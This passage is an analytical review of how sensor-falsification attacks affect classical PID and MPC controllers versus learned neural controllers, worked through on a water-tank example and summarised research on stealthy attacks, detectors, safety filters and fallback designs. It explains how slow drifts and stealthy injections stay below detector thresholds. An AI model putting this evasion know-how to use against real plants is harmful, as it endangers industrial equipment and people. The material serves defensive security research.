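|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 | 11% |
| Tank 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1% |
| Tanks 1 and 4 | 85,365 | 75,793 | 11% |
| Tanks 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 | 15% |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 | 16% |

The figures are squares, so a reduction of 11 to 16% shortens a typical half-width by only 6 to 8%. They are also upper limits on what an attacker could do, not measured damage, and they combine water levels with the controllers' internal states. The sensor the attacker reaches matters far more than the version of the controller.

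In a simulated attack on tank 1's sensor, the optimised version protected tanks 1 and 4 better than the original but tanks 2 and 3 slightly worse. The calculation also assumed very small disturbances, equivalent to at most 0.003 volts on pumps that run at 3 volts. A plant with larger disturbances might have to give up more performance for the same protection. Still, all the versions in the table are linear controllers derived from the same pair of PI loops, so differences in attack impact of this size don't show whether learning makes a controller more vulnerable.

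### What learning adds

Learning may still make high gains and thin margins more likely, because a training algorithm raises whatever gain improves the reward. On a simulated tank without a delay, a reward based only on the level error keeps improving as the gain rises, because the model includes no penalty for high gain. If the real valve acts 10 seconds late, any proportional gain above 0.157 makes the level oscillate. An engineer who tuned a PI loop on the same flawed model could make the same mistake, but would see an unusually large gain on the screen before switching the loop on.

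Venkataraman and Seiler ran the whole search 25 times with the same settings on their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft. By the measure used in training, the resulting controllers were all nearly optimal, 4% to 18% worse than the optimal LQG controller. But their stability margins varied widely. The disk margin, a single number that covers simultaneous errors in gain and phase, ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, where 1 means no margin. The most fragile controller would therefore amplify some false oscillation at least 76 times, compared with a minimum of about 3 times for the most robust.

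The experiment shows that the stability margin is left to chance when the reward ignores it, so anyone who chose among these controllers by reward alone could easily have picked a fragile one. It doesn't show that learning produces thinner margins than classical optimal design, because every one of these controllers had a wider margin than the optimal LQG controller, whose margin was 1.0091. These were also linear controllers with six adjustable numbers, not neural policies.

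The argument that nobody inspects a learned controller's gains is stronger. An engineer can read a PI loop's gains directly and list those of a small explicit MPC region by region. By Karg and Lucia's formulas, a network with two inputs, one output and five layers of ten units has 481 parameters but can have more than six million linear regions. Explicit MPC is not always readable either, because its number of regions grows exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of constraints.

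Engineers can test a controller even when they can't work out its behavior by inspecting it. Karg and Lucia simulate their controller from many random starting states and count how often it violates a constraint. By the formula they use, about 26,500 runs are enough to be 99% sure that the measured rate is within one percentage point of the true one. This works for normal operation but not for attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose readings at random.

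Engineers can test margins too. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that margins can be estimated from data, without a plant model. For example, engineers could multiply a policy's command by a slowly rising factor in the simulator and record the factor at which the plant begins to oscillate. One such test covers every operating point for a linear controller on a linear plant, but engineers would have to repeat it across the operating range for a neural policy. For a hybrid controller, they would also have to repeat it across the gains that the learned component may set.

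## Does sensitivity to small changes matter if the attacker can write any sensor value?

High gains and small stability margins help an attacker who can change each reading only slightly. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, argue that research on neural networks has focused too much on this attacker. Someone who controls a sensor has no reason to keep the changes small, and control theory suggests that a well-hidden falsification should grow over time. If so, the least sensitive controller may be no safer than the most sensitive one, because both act on whatever values the attacker sends.

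### A constant bias

Suppose a sensor reports the true value plus a constant b, and the controller brings the reported value to the setpoint r. Then

true value + b = r, so true value = r − b

The plant ends up off target by exactly the bias in the measurement. This holds for any controller that brings the measured value to the setpoint. A PI loop does so through its integral term, and most industrial MPCs do so through their disturbance estimate. The hybrid PID controller of Garcés and colleagues ends with the same error if it settles with an integral gain above zero.

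Real controllers miss the setpoint slightly. If a controller keeps the reported level within 1 cm of the setpoint, a 10 cm bias in that reported level produces a true error of 9 to 11 cm. The true errors of two such controllers can therefore differ by at most 2 cm, regardless of how the controllers work internally.

A neural policy without memory has no integral term to bring the level to the setpoint, but on the example tank this doesn't reduce the effect of a bias. The level holds steady only when the inflow is 0.01. If the policy gives that inflow at only one reported level, the steady reported level is the same with or without the bias, so the true level must shift by the full bias.

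The result changes if the tank is self-regulating, meaning that it drains faster when it is fuller. Suppose the outflow is 0.01 times the level. If the sensor reads 10 cm low, the level under the proportional-only controller now settles 6.7 cm too high instead of 10 cm. But the same controller leaves the level 6 cm too low if the outlet opens a fifth wider, so it resists the sensor bias only because it controls the level loosely.

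### The limit set by the valve

With the valve fully open, the example tank's level rises by 1 cm per second, so it takes at least 100 seconds to rise from 1.0 m to the rim, whatever the sensor reports. This limit holds for every controller, including one the attacker has installed in place of the original.

Ordinary controllers come very close to this worst case. If the reading sticks at zero, the PI loop and the MPC that assumes a constant outflow both open the valve fully at once, and the tank overflows after 100 seconds. With the MPC that estimates the outflow, the tank overflows after 107 seconds, because the estimated level takes about 16 seconds to fall close to zero. A neural policy would also reach 100 seconds if it opened the valve fully at a reading of zero, as any sensible policy should when a tank is empty.

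With the reading stuck at 0.9 m, the same three classical controllers took between 290 and 500 seconds. Most of that difference arose because the false reading was mild, and an attacker who can write any value does not have to choose a mild one.

Engineers can lower the limit by restricting the valve. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for linear systems that calculates which states an attacker could reach within the actuators' physical limits. The method then finds tighter artificial limits that keep dangerous states out of reach while restricting normal operation as little as possible. The paper illustrates the method with a simulated convoy of vehicles.

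On the example tank, an artificial limit on the inflow only delays overflow. A cap of 0.012 delays the fastest overflow to 500 seconds, but the controller then can't keep up if the outflow rises by more than a fifth. On the self-regulating tank, a cap of 0.018 prevents overflow altogether, because the level can never rise above 1.8 m, whatever the sensor reports. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) states more generally that limited commands can drive a linear plant only into a limited set of states if the plant and any filter on its commands are stable.

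### Unlimited deviation that no detector can see

A level reading that drops instantly from 1.0 m to zero is easy to notice. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) examines how much harm an attacker can do without giving any detector useful evidence of the attack.

They measure a detector's success by its advantage, which is the probability that it raises an alarm during an attack minus the probability that it raises one in normal operation. Random guessing has an advantage of zero. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector has an advantage above ε. If ε is 0.04, a detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases would catch at most 5% of such attacks.

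The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the closed loop, meaning the plant together with its controller, forgets its starting state. If two copies start in different states and meet the same disturbances, the distance between them after t steps must be at most

κ · (initial distance) · λ^t, with λ below 1

The second is that the plant alone is unstable, meaning that two copies that start in almost the same state and receive identical commands can end up any distance apart. Some chemical reactors behave this way because a hotter reaction releases heat faster.

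If both conditions hold, an attacker who can falsify every sensor can push the plant arbitrarily far from where it would have been, with ε as small as the attacker likes. The attacker must know the plant's equations, its current state and the controller's commands.

The proof uses a fake plant that starts in a slightly different state from the real one. The attacker reports the readings that the fake plant would produce, so the controller successfully regulates the fake plant. These readings look like those of a normal run that began slightly off target, and the effect of that initial difference soon dies out in the closed loop. But the real plant receives the commands meant for the fake one. The gap between their states, called the hidden error, grows because nothing corrects it and the plant is unstable.

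Khazraei and Pajic bound the best detector's advantage by

ε = √(1 − e^(−b)), where b = C·s0²/(1 − λ²)

Here s0 is the initial hidden error. C combines κ, the noise levels and the sensitivities of the sensors and of the controller's internal state. The controller influences C and λ, but the attacker chooses s0. Making s0 ten times smaller makes b a hundred times smaller under any controller. A different controller can force the attacker to start with a smaller error and wait longer, but no controller that stabilises the plant can rule out the attack.

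The simplest example is a plant with one state x, which multiplies any deviation by 1.1 at each step:

next x = 1.1·x + command + disturbance

If the attacker subtracts a hidden error s from each reading, s also grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. An initial error of 0.01 becomes 0.01 × 1.1^t after t steps, which passes 1 at step 49 and 10 at step 73. The controller doesn't appear in this formula, so the hidden error would grow at the same rate under a linear law, an MPC or a neural policy.

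A direct calculation for this plant shows that the detection limit doesn't depend on the controller either. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacked run produces the same readings as a normal run in which the last disturbance before the attack was 0.01 lower. Even a detector that measured the fake state exactly would gain an advantage of at most 4 percentage points from this difference, and later readings would not add to it.

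Khazraei and Pajic show that, for linear plants, the attacker needs to know only how the state evolves and how the sensors respond to it, whereas earlier attack designs also required the gains of the controller and the estimator. The attacker therefore does not need to know whether the plant runs on a PID loop or a neural policy.

Their main test used a simulated drone with a PID controller, hovering at a height of 10 m. An initial hidden error of 0.00001 moved it 20 m sideways within 50 seconds. Khazraei and colleagues had earlier attacked a simulated upright pendulum controlled by a network trained with reinforcement learning. The network read camera images and a speed sensor. The pendulum swung to an unsafe angle while the standard detector's signal looked the same as in normal operation. The attack therefore works against both classical and learned controllers, but the two tests used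 different machines, so they can't show which kind fails sooner.

According to Khazraei and colleagues, an attack is easier to hide when the closed loop settles faster, while the amount of harm depends on how unstable the plant is. They also note that a larger error in the image-reading network makes an attack harder to hide but worsens normal control. Fast settling and accurate image reading, which are both desirable in normal operation, therefore help an attacker go unnoticed.

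### Stable and integrating plants

Earlier work had shown that instability makes such attacks possible in linear systems. *Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (2015) proves that an attacker who falsifies only sensors can stay hidden while the falsification grows without limit if and only if the plant is unstable. This result doesn't cover integrating plants such as the example tank, which the paper treats separately. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) gives exact conditions under which a stealthy attack can destabilise a noisy linear system, and bounds the deviation in systems that don't meet them.

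The rows below show the difference for the one-state plant. Each hidden error starts at 0.01, and only the factor by which the plant multiplies deviations changes between rows.

| Factor per step | Kind of plant | Hidden error after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Unstable | 0.026 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 | Integrating, like the example tank | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | Stable | 0.0035 | 0.00005 |

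On a stable plant, the hidden error fades unless the attacker keeps renewing it, and renewing it leaves evidence. If the self-regulating tank's sensor reads 10 cm low, PI control raises the true level to 1.1 m, and the valve must pass 10% more water for as long as the bias lasts. The extra flow may look like an ordinary change in demand, but a detector can check for it.

The danger of instability is better established than how much protection stability gives. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022), an earlier version of Khazraei and Pajic's work, calls instability necessary and sufficient for the attack on linear systems. The 2023 version claims only that it is sufficient. Khazraei and colleagues say that a stable plant can provide security, but they leave the proof to later work.

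Integrating plants are less safe than the table suggests, because an attacker can keep increasing the hidden error. Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback*, analysed linear plants that contain a chain of integrators. Their proof covers controllers whose response to an error never reverses direction, such as a PI loop with positive gains. With one integrator, a constant bias changes the signal that the detector monitors only temporarily. A steadily growing bias may have a lasting effect on that signal, but the effect never exceeds a fixed size.

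The PI loop on the example tank behaves this way under the drift of 1 mm per second. If the attacker slows the drift to 0.01 mm per second, the reported level stays within 0.4 mm of the setpoint and the valve passes only 0.1% more than usual, but the tank still overflows after about 28 hours. Hassan and Sandberg bound the size of the trace, not the probability of detection, so a detector that averages over a long time might still detect the attack.

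### When checks reject some readings

The argument so far assumes that the controller accepts any value. Suppose instead that a range check on the example tank rejects every level reading below a chosen minimum, and the attacker holds the reading at that minimum.

| Lowest accepted reading | PI | MPC, outflow estimated | Proportional only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100 s | 107 s | 100 s |
| 0.5 m | 100 s | 120 s | 100 s |
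| 0.8 m | 175 s | 210 s | 250 s |

The controllers differ more as the check becomes stricter. With a minimum of 0.8 m, the proportional-only controller gives an operator over 40% more time than the PI loop. Low gain and the lack of an integral term are therefore an advantage for this tank. A neural policy could fall anywhere in the range, depending on what it learned to do at 0.8 m.

The controllers differ much less under rate checks. The tank's level can't change by more than 1 cm per second, so a check could reject any reading that changes faster. An attacker who lowers the reading at exactly that speed overflows the tank after 123 seconds under PI control and 125 under proportional control. A slow drift also passes the check, and it overflows the tank at nearly the same time under all the classical controllers.

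Neither check keeps the reported value close to the true one. Comparing the reported value with a second, trustworthy instrument can do that, which limits an attacker who could otherwise write any value to bounded perturbations. By the bias result, these can cause only a small lasting error, so most of the remaining danger comes from amplification, as when the high-gain controller with a delayed valve magnified a small false ripple.

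Controllers with low gains and few inputs, usually PI loops, are less sensitive to small changes in measurements. For linear controllers, this follows from the mathematics. Experiments on robots and power grids show that neural policies can be very sensitive to small changes, but it remains a conjecture that they are more sensitive than well-tuned industrial controllers doing the same job.

### When some readings stay true

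To hide an attack completely, the attacker must control every sensor that registers the growing error. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proves that in linear systems, an attacker can push the plant arbitrarily far without detection only if some unstable motion of the plant shows up in the compromised sensors alone. Khazraei and Pajic likewise calculate the smallest set of sensors an attacker must falsify. Which sensors the attacker needs depends on the plant and where its sensors are placed, not on the controller.

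The 2017 paper finds that guaranteeing the integrity of some measurements, even only occasionally, greatly limits stealthy attacks on unstable plants. In the one-state example, the hidden error grows from 0.01 to 0.45 in 40 steps. A genuine reading at that point would differ from the expected one by several times the normal disturbance.

The controller's design matters again when true and false readings arrive together, because it determines how much weight each gets. Suppose the example tank has two level sensors and a PI controller uses their average. If one sensor sticks at 0.9 m, the average still rises half as fast as the true level. The level peaks at 1.12 m and settles at 1.10 m, whereas a PI controller that reads only the false sensor lets the tank overflow. If the false sensor sticks at zero instead, the tank overflows after about 160 seconds even with averaging.

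A controller that weights redundant sensors evenly therefore has an advantage over one that relies on a single sensor, if the attacker reaches that sensor. This advantage is easy to show on the tank. An MPC's estimator can combine sensors this way, and so can a neural policy. But a policy may instead learn large, opposing gains, which magnify any difference between the sensors' readings. It is an open question whether training on industrial plants tends to produce even weighting or opposing gains.

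### When the attacker lacks a model

The stealthy attack on unstable plants requires much more knowledge of the plant than a constant bias or stuck reading, which requires almost none. Khazraei and Pajic tested a version of the stealthy attack designed from a linear approximation of a pole balanced on a cart. The approximation became less accurate as the pole fell, and when the pole had reached 23 degrees, the detector raised alarms at almost ten times its normal rate of 0.2%.

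A version of the theorem also covers an attacker who can only estimate the plant's state. The attack can still cause unlimited deviation, but how well it stays hidden depends on the accuracy of the estimate. On the cart, a small estimation error left the attack fairly well hidden, while an error ten times larger could expose it.

This version sometimes requires the attacker to run a copy of the controller to work out its commands, and the proof assumes that any error in the copy's starting state dies out. A memoryless neural policy meets this condition automatically, but a PI controller doesn't, because an error in the starting value of its integral persists. The integral term might therefore make a PI loop slightly harder to attack unnoticed. This is a conjecture, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The possible advantage disappears on plants where the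 command is added to the next state, as the inflow is in the example tank.

An attacker can also learn from the plant's response. *Model-free False Data Injection Attack in Networked Control Systems* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that varies the injected data slightly, observes the output and adjusts. In a simulated two-state system with a fixed linear controller, the attack made the output follow a path the attacker had chosen. Without noise, the attack came closer to optimal the longer it ran and the faster the system settled, so a responsive controller again helped the attacker.

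The paper by Luo and colleagues is weaker evidence about false readings than its title suggests. In its equations, the injected data changes the plant's state directly, while a falsified sensor can change it only through the controller. The paper also doesn't compare controllers, and an attacker still needs knowledge of the detector to stay hidden. One of its tests ran for 40,000 steps, or about 11 hours at one step per second.

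To exploit a particular network's fragility, an attacker needs information about that network or a good substitute for it. In the wheeled robot attack, recordings and a simulator were enough. Against someone who has neither, a neural policy might be safer than a PI loop because its response is harder to guess. This is also still a conjecture, and some policies performed badly even under random changes.

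### When the speed of harm counts

The theorem shows that the deviation can grow without limit, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. On the one-state plant, an attacker can speed up the attack by starting with a hidden error of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The error then passes 1 at step 25 rather than step 49, but the best detector's possible advantage rises from 4 to 38 percentage points. The controller affects neither the error's growth nor the detector's possible advantage.

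The example tank takes at least 100 seconds to overflow, or about 150 if the controller limits how fast the inflow may change. Any type of controller can have such a limit, so the delay depends on how fast the controller changes the inflow rather than on its type. A policy trained only to remove level errors quickly could do worse because its training wouldn't discourage fast changes, but an aggressively tuned PI loop would also do worse. The extra 50 seconds prevent the overflow if an operator needs two minutes to reach a manual shut-off valve, but not if the operator needs ten.

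## Do limits, detectors and operators protect classical loops better than learned ones?

A limit on how fast a valve may move slows an attack under any controller. PID loops might still be better protected, because their known gains bound their response to a false reading and people understand that response well enough to notice when something is wrong.

### Which bounds belong to the control law

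On the example tank, the equipment around the controller sets the firmest limits. The valve passes at most 0.02 cubic metres per second, whatever command it receives. An interlock could also limit the level, such as a float switch with its own wiring that shuts the valve at 1.8 m. If the reading sticks at 0.9 m, the water reaches the switch after about 250 seconds under the PI loop. If the reading sticks at zero, the water reaches it after 80 seconds under any controller that fully opens the valve. The water stops at 1.8 m in both cases, and a neural policy gets the same protection as a PI loop.

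This protection depends on the switch having its own measurement. If it took the level from the falsified sensor, it would receive 0.9 m and never trip. The interlock must also leave the plant in a safe state. If it only shuts the valve and the outflow continues, the tank is empty three minutes later.

A known gain, by contrast, is a property of the control law. Take any sequence of readings lasting T seconds and change each reading by at most δ. The PI command at the end changes by at most

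Kp·δ + Ki·δ·T

For a false error of 10 cm lasting 100 seconds, the bound is 0.003, or 15% of the valve's range. But it keeps growing unless an engineer clamps the integral term, and a clamp set at the valve's range acts too late to protect the tank.

A neural policy without memory has no integral term to accumulate error. Its designer can add a final layer that keeps the command within a fixed range, but its gain within that range is unknown. A PI loop's immediate response to a false reading is therefore easier to bound than a neural policy's, but its response may be larger if the false reading persists.

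### What a detector can check

An anomaly detector usually compares each reading with a prediction. Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021), in *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a common design in which an estimator predicts the next reading from earlier readings and commands. For one sensor, the detector divides the gap r between reading and prediction by its normal standard deviation σ, squares the result and adds up the last few values:

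g = Σ (r/σ)²

It raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller falsifications but causes more false alarms.

The estimator from the example tank's MPC can do this job alongside any controller. Suppose the normal gap has a standard deviation of 5 mm and the detector checks one reading at a time. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 6.6, or a gap of 13 mm. If the reading drifts by 1 mm per second, the gap passes 13 mm after about 17 seconds and peaks at 24 mm. A drift one tenth as fast produces a peak gap of only 2.4 mm, yet the tank still overflows in under three hours. Adding up ten readings helps little, because the average of g rises only from 10 to about 12, while the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is 23.

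These gaps are identical under PI control, MPC and a neural policy. The valve's flow raises the actual level and the predicted level equally, so it cancels out of the difference. It cancels whenever the detector knows the actual flow and the false reading equals the true one plus an offset the attacker fixed in advance.

With a stuck reading, the controller does affect the gap. Under every controller, the gap first jumps to 10 cm, which triggers the alarm at once. The PI loop then keeps opening the valve, which leaves a lasting gap of 4 cm. A proportional-only controller or a neural policy without memory holds the valve still, and with the proportional-only controller the gap falls below 13 mm after about 160 seconds. The stuck reading is easier to detect with the PI loop because that loop does more harm.

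Because attackers can keep the gap below a fixed threshold, Koley and colleagues use reinforcement learning to adjust the threshold and the number of readings in the sum. A plant with only PI loops may therefore still depend on a learned component for protection.

### Recomputing the controller's commands

A detector on a second computer can also check a PI controller by recalculating every command from the loop's settings, its readings and the starting value of its integral. If a recorded command differs from the recalculated one, someone has probably changed the program or its output. False readings cause no difference, because the controller responds correctly to the values it receives.

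A second copy of a neural policy can check the first by recalculating its commands, even if the control logic isn't readable, because a policy with fixed weights gives the same command for the same inputs, apart from rounding. If the policy has no memory, the copy doesn't need a starting value. The check is harder if the policy chooses actions at random or keeps learning during operation, because the copy then also needs the random numbers or the current weights.

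The people who monitor a plant often have no access to its control program, so Zhou and colleagues recover the controller's formula from recorded inputs and outputs. Their program proposes formulas, simulates them and favours short ones that fit the records. In tests on 79 simulated voltage regulators, the recovered PID formulas had an average fit of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. For their simulated power-grid controller, the recovered formula corresponds to a proportional gain of 2.10 and an integral gain of 0.64, compared with true gains of 2.1 and 0.6.

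Neural networks trained to predict the controller's output detected tampering almost as well as Zhou and colleagues' formulas. Zhou and colleagues measure detection by the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On three kinds of attack on the grid controller, the formulas scored between 0.98 and 1.00, and one of the networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The formulas had a larger advantage on recordings from a small water treatment plant, where they scored 0.83 and the best competing method scored 0.76. All of these scores use the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator could not know in advance.

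Of the 36 attacks in the water plant recordings, 17 falsified sensors. The formulas could not detect 11 of these because the false value had no fixed relationship with any valve or pump, so the researchers added simple range checks. One check raised an alarm if a level reading fell outside 780 to 1,020, the range seen in normal operation, but it would miss a false level within that range.

Classical control does not always give a readable formula either. Zhou and colleagues exclude MPC because they cannot express its optimisation as a simple equation, and they also exclude control programs with dozens of branches. Even a recovered formula may be hard to interpret. One of their rules for a pump multiplies the cube of one sensor's reading by another sensor's reading, then subtracts a product of two more values. The rule matches normal operation, but an operator would struggle to say why.

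### What an operator can work out

An operator of the PI-controlled tank sees the level reading stay at 0.9 m while the valve opens from 60% to 75% in under five minutes. If the outflow has not changed, more water is entering than leaving, so the level should be rising. This reasoning depends on knowing the tank, and it works equally well when a neural policy controls the valve.

Knowing the PI law then helps the operator diagnose the fault. The operator can confirm that a constant error of 10 cm should open the valve at the observed rate, and conclude that the controller is working and the fault is a bad sensor or a leak. With a neural policy, an engineer would have to run the second copy to reach the same conclusion, which might take too long to protect the tank. But under a constant bias or a slow drift, the PI loop's display looks almost normal, so a readable control law doesn't help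 the operator notice the fault.

Zhou and colleagues argue that readable rules help operators trace an attack. Their experiments measure how accurately the rules detect attacks, but no operators took part, so the results don't show whether people diagnose false readings faster on a PI loop than on a learned one.

### Networks with a capped gain

Designers can also give a neural policy a known limit on its gain. A controller f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for any two sets of readings x1 and x2,

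|f(x1) − f(x2)| ≤ K·|x1 − x2|

The tank's proportional-only controller satisfies this bound with K equal to its gain of 0.02. Suppose a network without memory has the same bound and passes 0.01 at a reported level of 1.0 m. At a reported level of 0.9 m it can pass at most 0.012, so the tank takes at least 500 seconds to overflow, compared with 290 under the PI loop. If the reading sticks at zero, the valve can open fully within the bound, and the tank can again overflow in 100 seconds.

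The guarantee weakens if the network also receives past readings. The change in inputs is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so if the last 36 readings are all 10 cm too low, the total change is 60 cm. A bound of 0.02 then again allows the valve to open fully.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested such bounds on a simulated pendulum that a policy must swing upright. With true readings, the best policy switches abruptly between full force in opposite directions. A bound of 4 smoothed these switches and lowered the reward only from −153 to −157. The bounded policy kept the pendulum upright under a calculated attack and under a 0.1-second delay, while the ordinary policy failed under both. A bound of 3 was too tight and made control worse.

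How the bound was imposed mattered more in Barbara and colleagues' second test, the video game *Pong*, where the best possible score is 21. An ordinary network scored 20.1 with true images. A network with a bound of 10 scored 19.5, and an attacker had to change the images at least ten times as much to beat the bounded network. But with spectral normalisation, a widely used method that limits each layer separately, the score was −19.4 with a bound of 10 and 14.8 with a bound of 100. This method overestimates the gain of the whole network, so it ruled out policies that would have met the bound.

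*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound that does not weaken as the number of inputs grows. Its network scores each possible action, and the policy takes the highest-scoring one. No score can change by more than the largest change in any single input, so the chosen action stays the same unless some input changes by at least half the gap between the two highest scores. In four Atari games, this guaranteed that more than 99.6% of actions would stay the same under changes of up to 0.4% of the pixel range.

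### Training on false readings

In adversarial training, a program attacks the policy's inputs during training so that the policy learns to perform well despite the attacks. Barbara and colleagues note that this does not limit the policy's sensitivity to attacks it did not meet in training.

Nie and colleagues compared several methods on the game *RoadRunner*. Each column heading is the largest change to any pixel, as a share of that pixel's range.

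| Average score | True images | 0.4% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43,390 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with provable bounds | 12,107 | 5,753 | – |
| Penalty for sensitivity to small changes | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 |
| Training loss based on worst-case bounds | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| Capped gain | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 |

Protection lowered one policy's normal score by 72% and did not lower the others' scores. The effect also depends on the task. On the game *Jumper*, training with worst-case bounds lowered the score with true images from 8.69 to 6.59, whereas Chung and Zhang's grid controller improved when trained on false readings. These methods can make a neural policy much less sensitive with little loss of normal performance, but results from games are weak evidence of how much performance would be lost in a chemical plant.

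Another approach filters the policy's inputs without changing the policy. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator by averaging the outputs of three filters. An attack cut the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9, and the filters restored it to 18.4. The attack used the policy's gradients but did not account for the filters, so an attacker who knew about them might do more damage. The paper also doesn't report how the filters affect the reward when there is no attack.

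### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the controller and the actuator and changes a command only if it would bring the plant too close to a limit. On the example tank, a filter that keeps the level below 1.8 m could require

q − 0.01 ≤ 0.01·(1.8 − y)

where y is the reported level. The closer the level is to 1.8 m, the more slowly it may rise. With true readings, this works whatever controller produces the command. If readings may be wrong by up to 2 cm, the level still cannot exceed 1.82 m, so the filter is a good defence against attacks that exploit a network's sensitivity to small changes.

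A stuck reading defeats the filter, as it defeated the tank MPC's limit of 1.8 m. While the reported level stays at 0.9 m, the filter permits an inflow of up to 0.019. The tank overflows after 290 seconds, before the PI loop would exceed that inflow at 700 seconds. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) states that the guarantee holds only if the command satisfies the filter's rule at the plant's true state.

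Drone experiments in *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) confirm the problem. The team used a filter to keep a drone inside a square area and falsified one of its position readings. The drone left the area in simulation and in real flight when the reading was held constant or scaled down. Adding random noise did not push it out. A constant shift equal to 4% of the area's width did no harm in simulation, but a shift of 25% pushed the real drone out.

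Tan and colleagues' improved filter uses duplicate sensors. It calculates every state that would fit the recent readings if at most one sensor were false, then permits only commands that are safe for all of those states. On a tank with two level sensors, one stuck at 0.9 m and the other accurate, it would restrict the valve according to the higher level without identifying the false sensor. In every case where the drone had left the area, the improved filter brought it back inside. However, the second set of readings in the flight tests was a software copy of the first, so the tests did not show how two independent sensors would behave.

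Even with redundant sensors, a controller may have no safe command. If one tank sensor shows a level above the upper limit and the other shows a level below the lower limit, the valve can't correct both. Tan and colleagues make their drone stop when its sensors conflict like this, but many chemical processes have no equally safe way to stop. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions for guaranteeing safety, which depend on the plant's dynamics and the number of falsified sensors.

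### Falling back to PID

Engineers can also keep a simple controller ready to take over from a learned one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, called Simplex, in which a monitor switches control of the plant between a high-performance controller and a simpler, safe one. The plant performs less well whenever the safe controller is running it.

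Falling back to a PI loop helps against small, coordinated changes to many readings. If slight errors in 50 readings mislead a neural policy, the reported level still follows the true one closely, so the monitor can detect the level leaving its normal range. The PI loop that then takes over reads only the level, so only one of the 50 errors affects it.

But both controllers usually receive the same measurements, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains. Suppose the tank's monitor switches to the PI loop when the reported level leaves the range from 0.7 to 1.3 m. A reading stuck at 0.9 m never triggers the switch. If the reading sticks at 0.5 m, the monitor switches to the PI loop, which opens the valve fully and overflows the tank in 100 seconds. A cautious neural policy might have taken longer. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025),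 a survey of resilience in control systems, also concludes that Simplex does not address falsified sensors.

The survey describes another design, which sends each input to the backup controller after a delay so that the backup can discard any input that crashes the main controller. A false level reading of 0.9 m would not crash the main controller, so the backup would accept it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensors so that they are less likely to fail together. Only different sensors help against false readings, as with the separately wired PI loops in the two-tier chemical plant. A neural policy with its own wired sensor could also serve as a fallback.

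## What have direct comparisons of learned and classical controllers found?

At least five studies have tested learned and classical controllers under the same false data, and the learned controller did better in all five. These results seem to contradict the experiments in which small input changes made neural policies perform badly. But in several of these five studies, the learned controller also had an advantage the classical one lacked, such as experience of the attacks or a more accurate model of the plant.

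### Hybrid controllers on a first-order plant

Garcés and colleagues tested their hybrid PID and MPC controllers on a simulated plant with one state:

next x = (1 − Ts/τ)·x + (Ts·K/τ)·u

Here x is the plant's output, u the command, Ts the time between samples, τ a measure of how slowly the plant responds, and K the plant's gain. Under a constant command the output settles at K·u, so a controller acting on a frozen reading can push the output only as far as the largest command allows, as with the self-regulating tank.

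The attacks made measurements drift, amplified their noise or froze them. The tests also included ordinary noise, lost packets and delays of up to two samples.

The researchers trained each hybrid with two algorithms and four reward functions, for 16 combinations in all. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in each update, gave more consistent results than deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The choice of reward function also markedly affected resilience.

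| Reward function | What raises the reward | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | Reducing e² + λ·I², where e is the error and I the accumulated error | 1 |
| Exponential | Avoiding errors, with large ones penalised very steeply | 2 |
| Progressive | Reducing the squared error from one step to the next | 3 |
| Linear | Keeping the absolute error small | 4 |

The way the progressive reward is calculated may explain its poor resilience. At each step, it is proportional to the previous squared error minus the present one. Summed over a run without discounting, all the terms cancel except the first and last squared errors. A policy therefore loses little reward by letting the output stray during an attack, as long as it returns before the end of the run. The Lyapunov reward's terms cancel in the same way, but an excursion to one side leaves an accumulated error that still counts. This cancellation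 doesn't explain why the linear reward, which penalises the error at every step, came last.

For the final comparison, Garcés and colleagues chose the hybrid MPC with PPO and the Lyapunov reward for its resilience, and the hybrid PID with DDPG and the progressive reward for its accuracy. Both had a lower and less variable mean error than the reference controllers. The hybrid MPC had the smallest deviations, while the hybrid PID reacted more sharply around the attacks. Since even the hybrid they considered less robust outperformed the reference controllers, selecting the best of 16 combinations can't explain the whole result.

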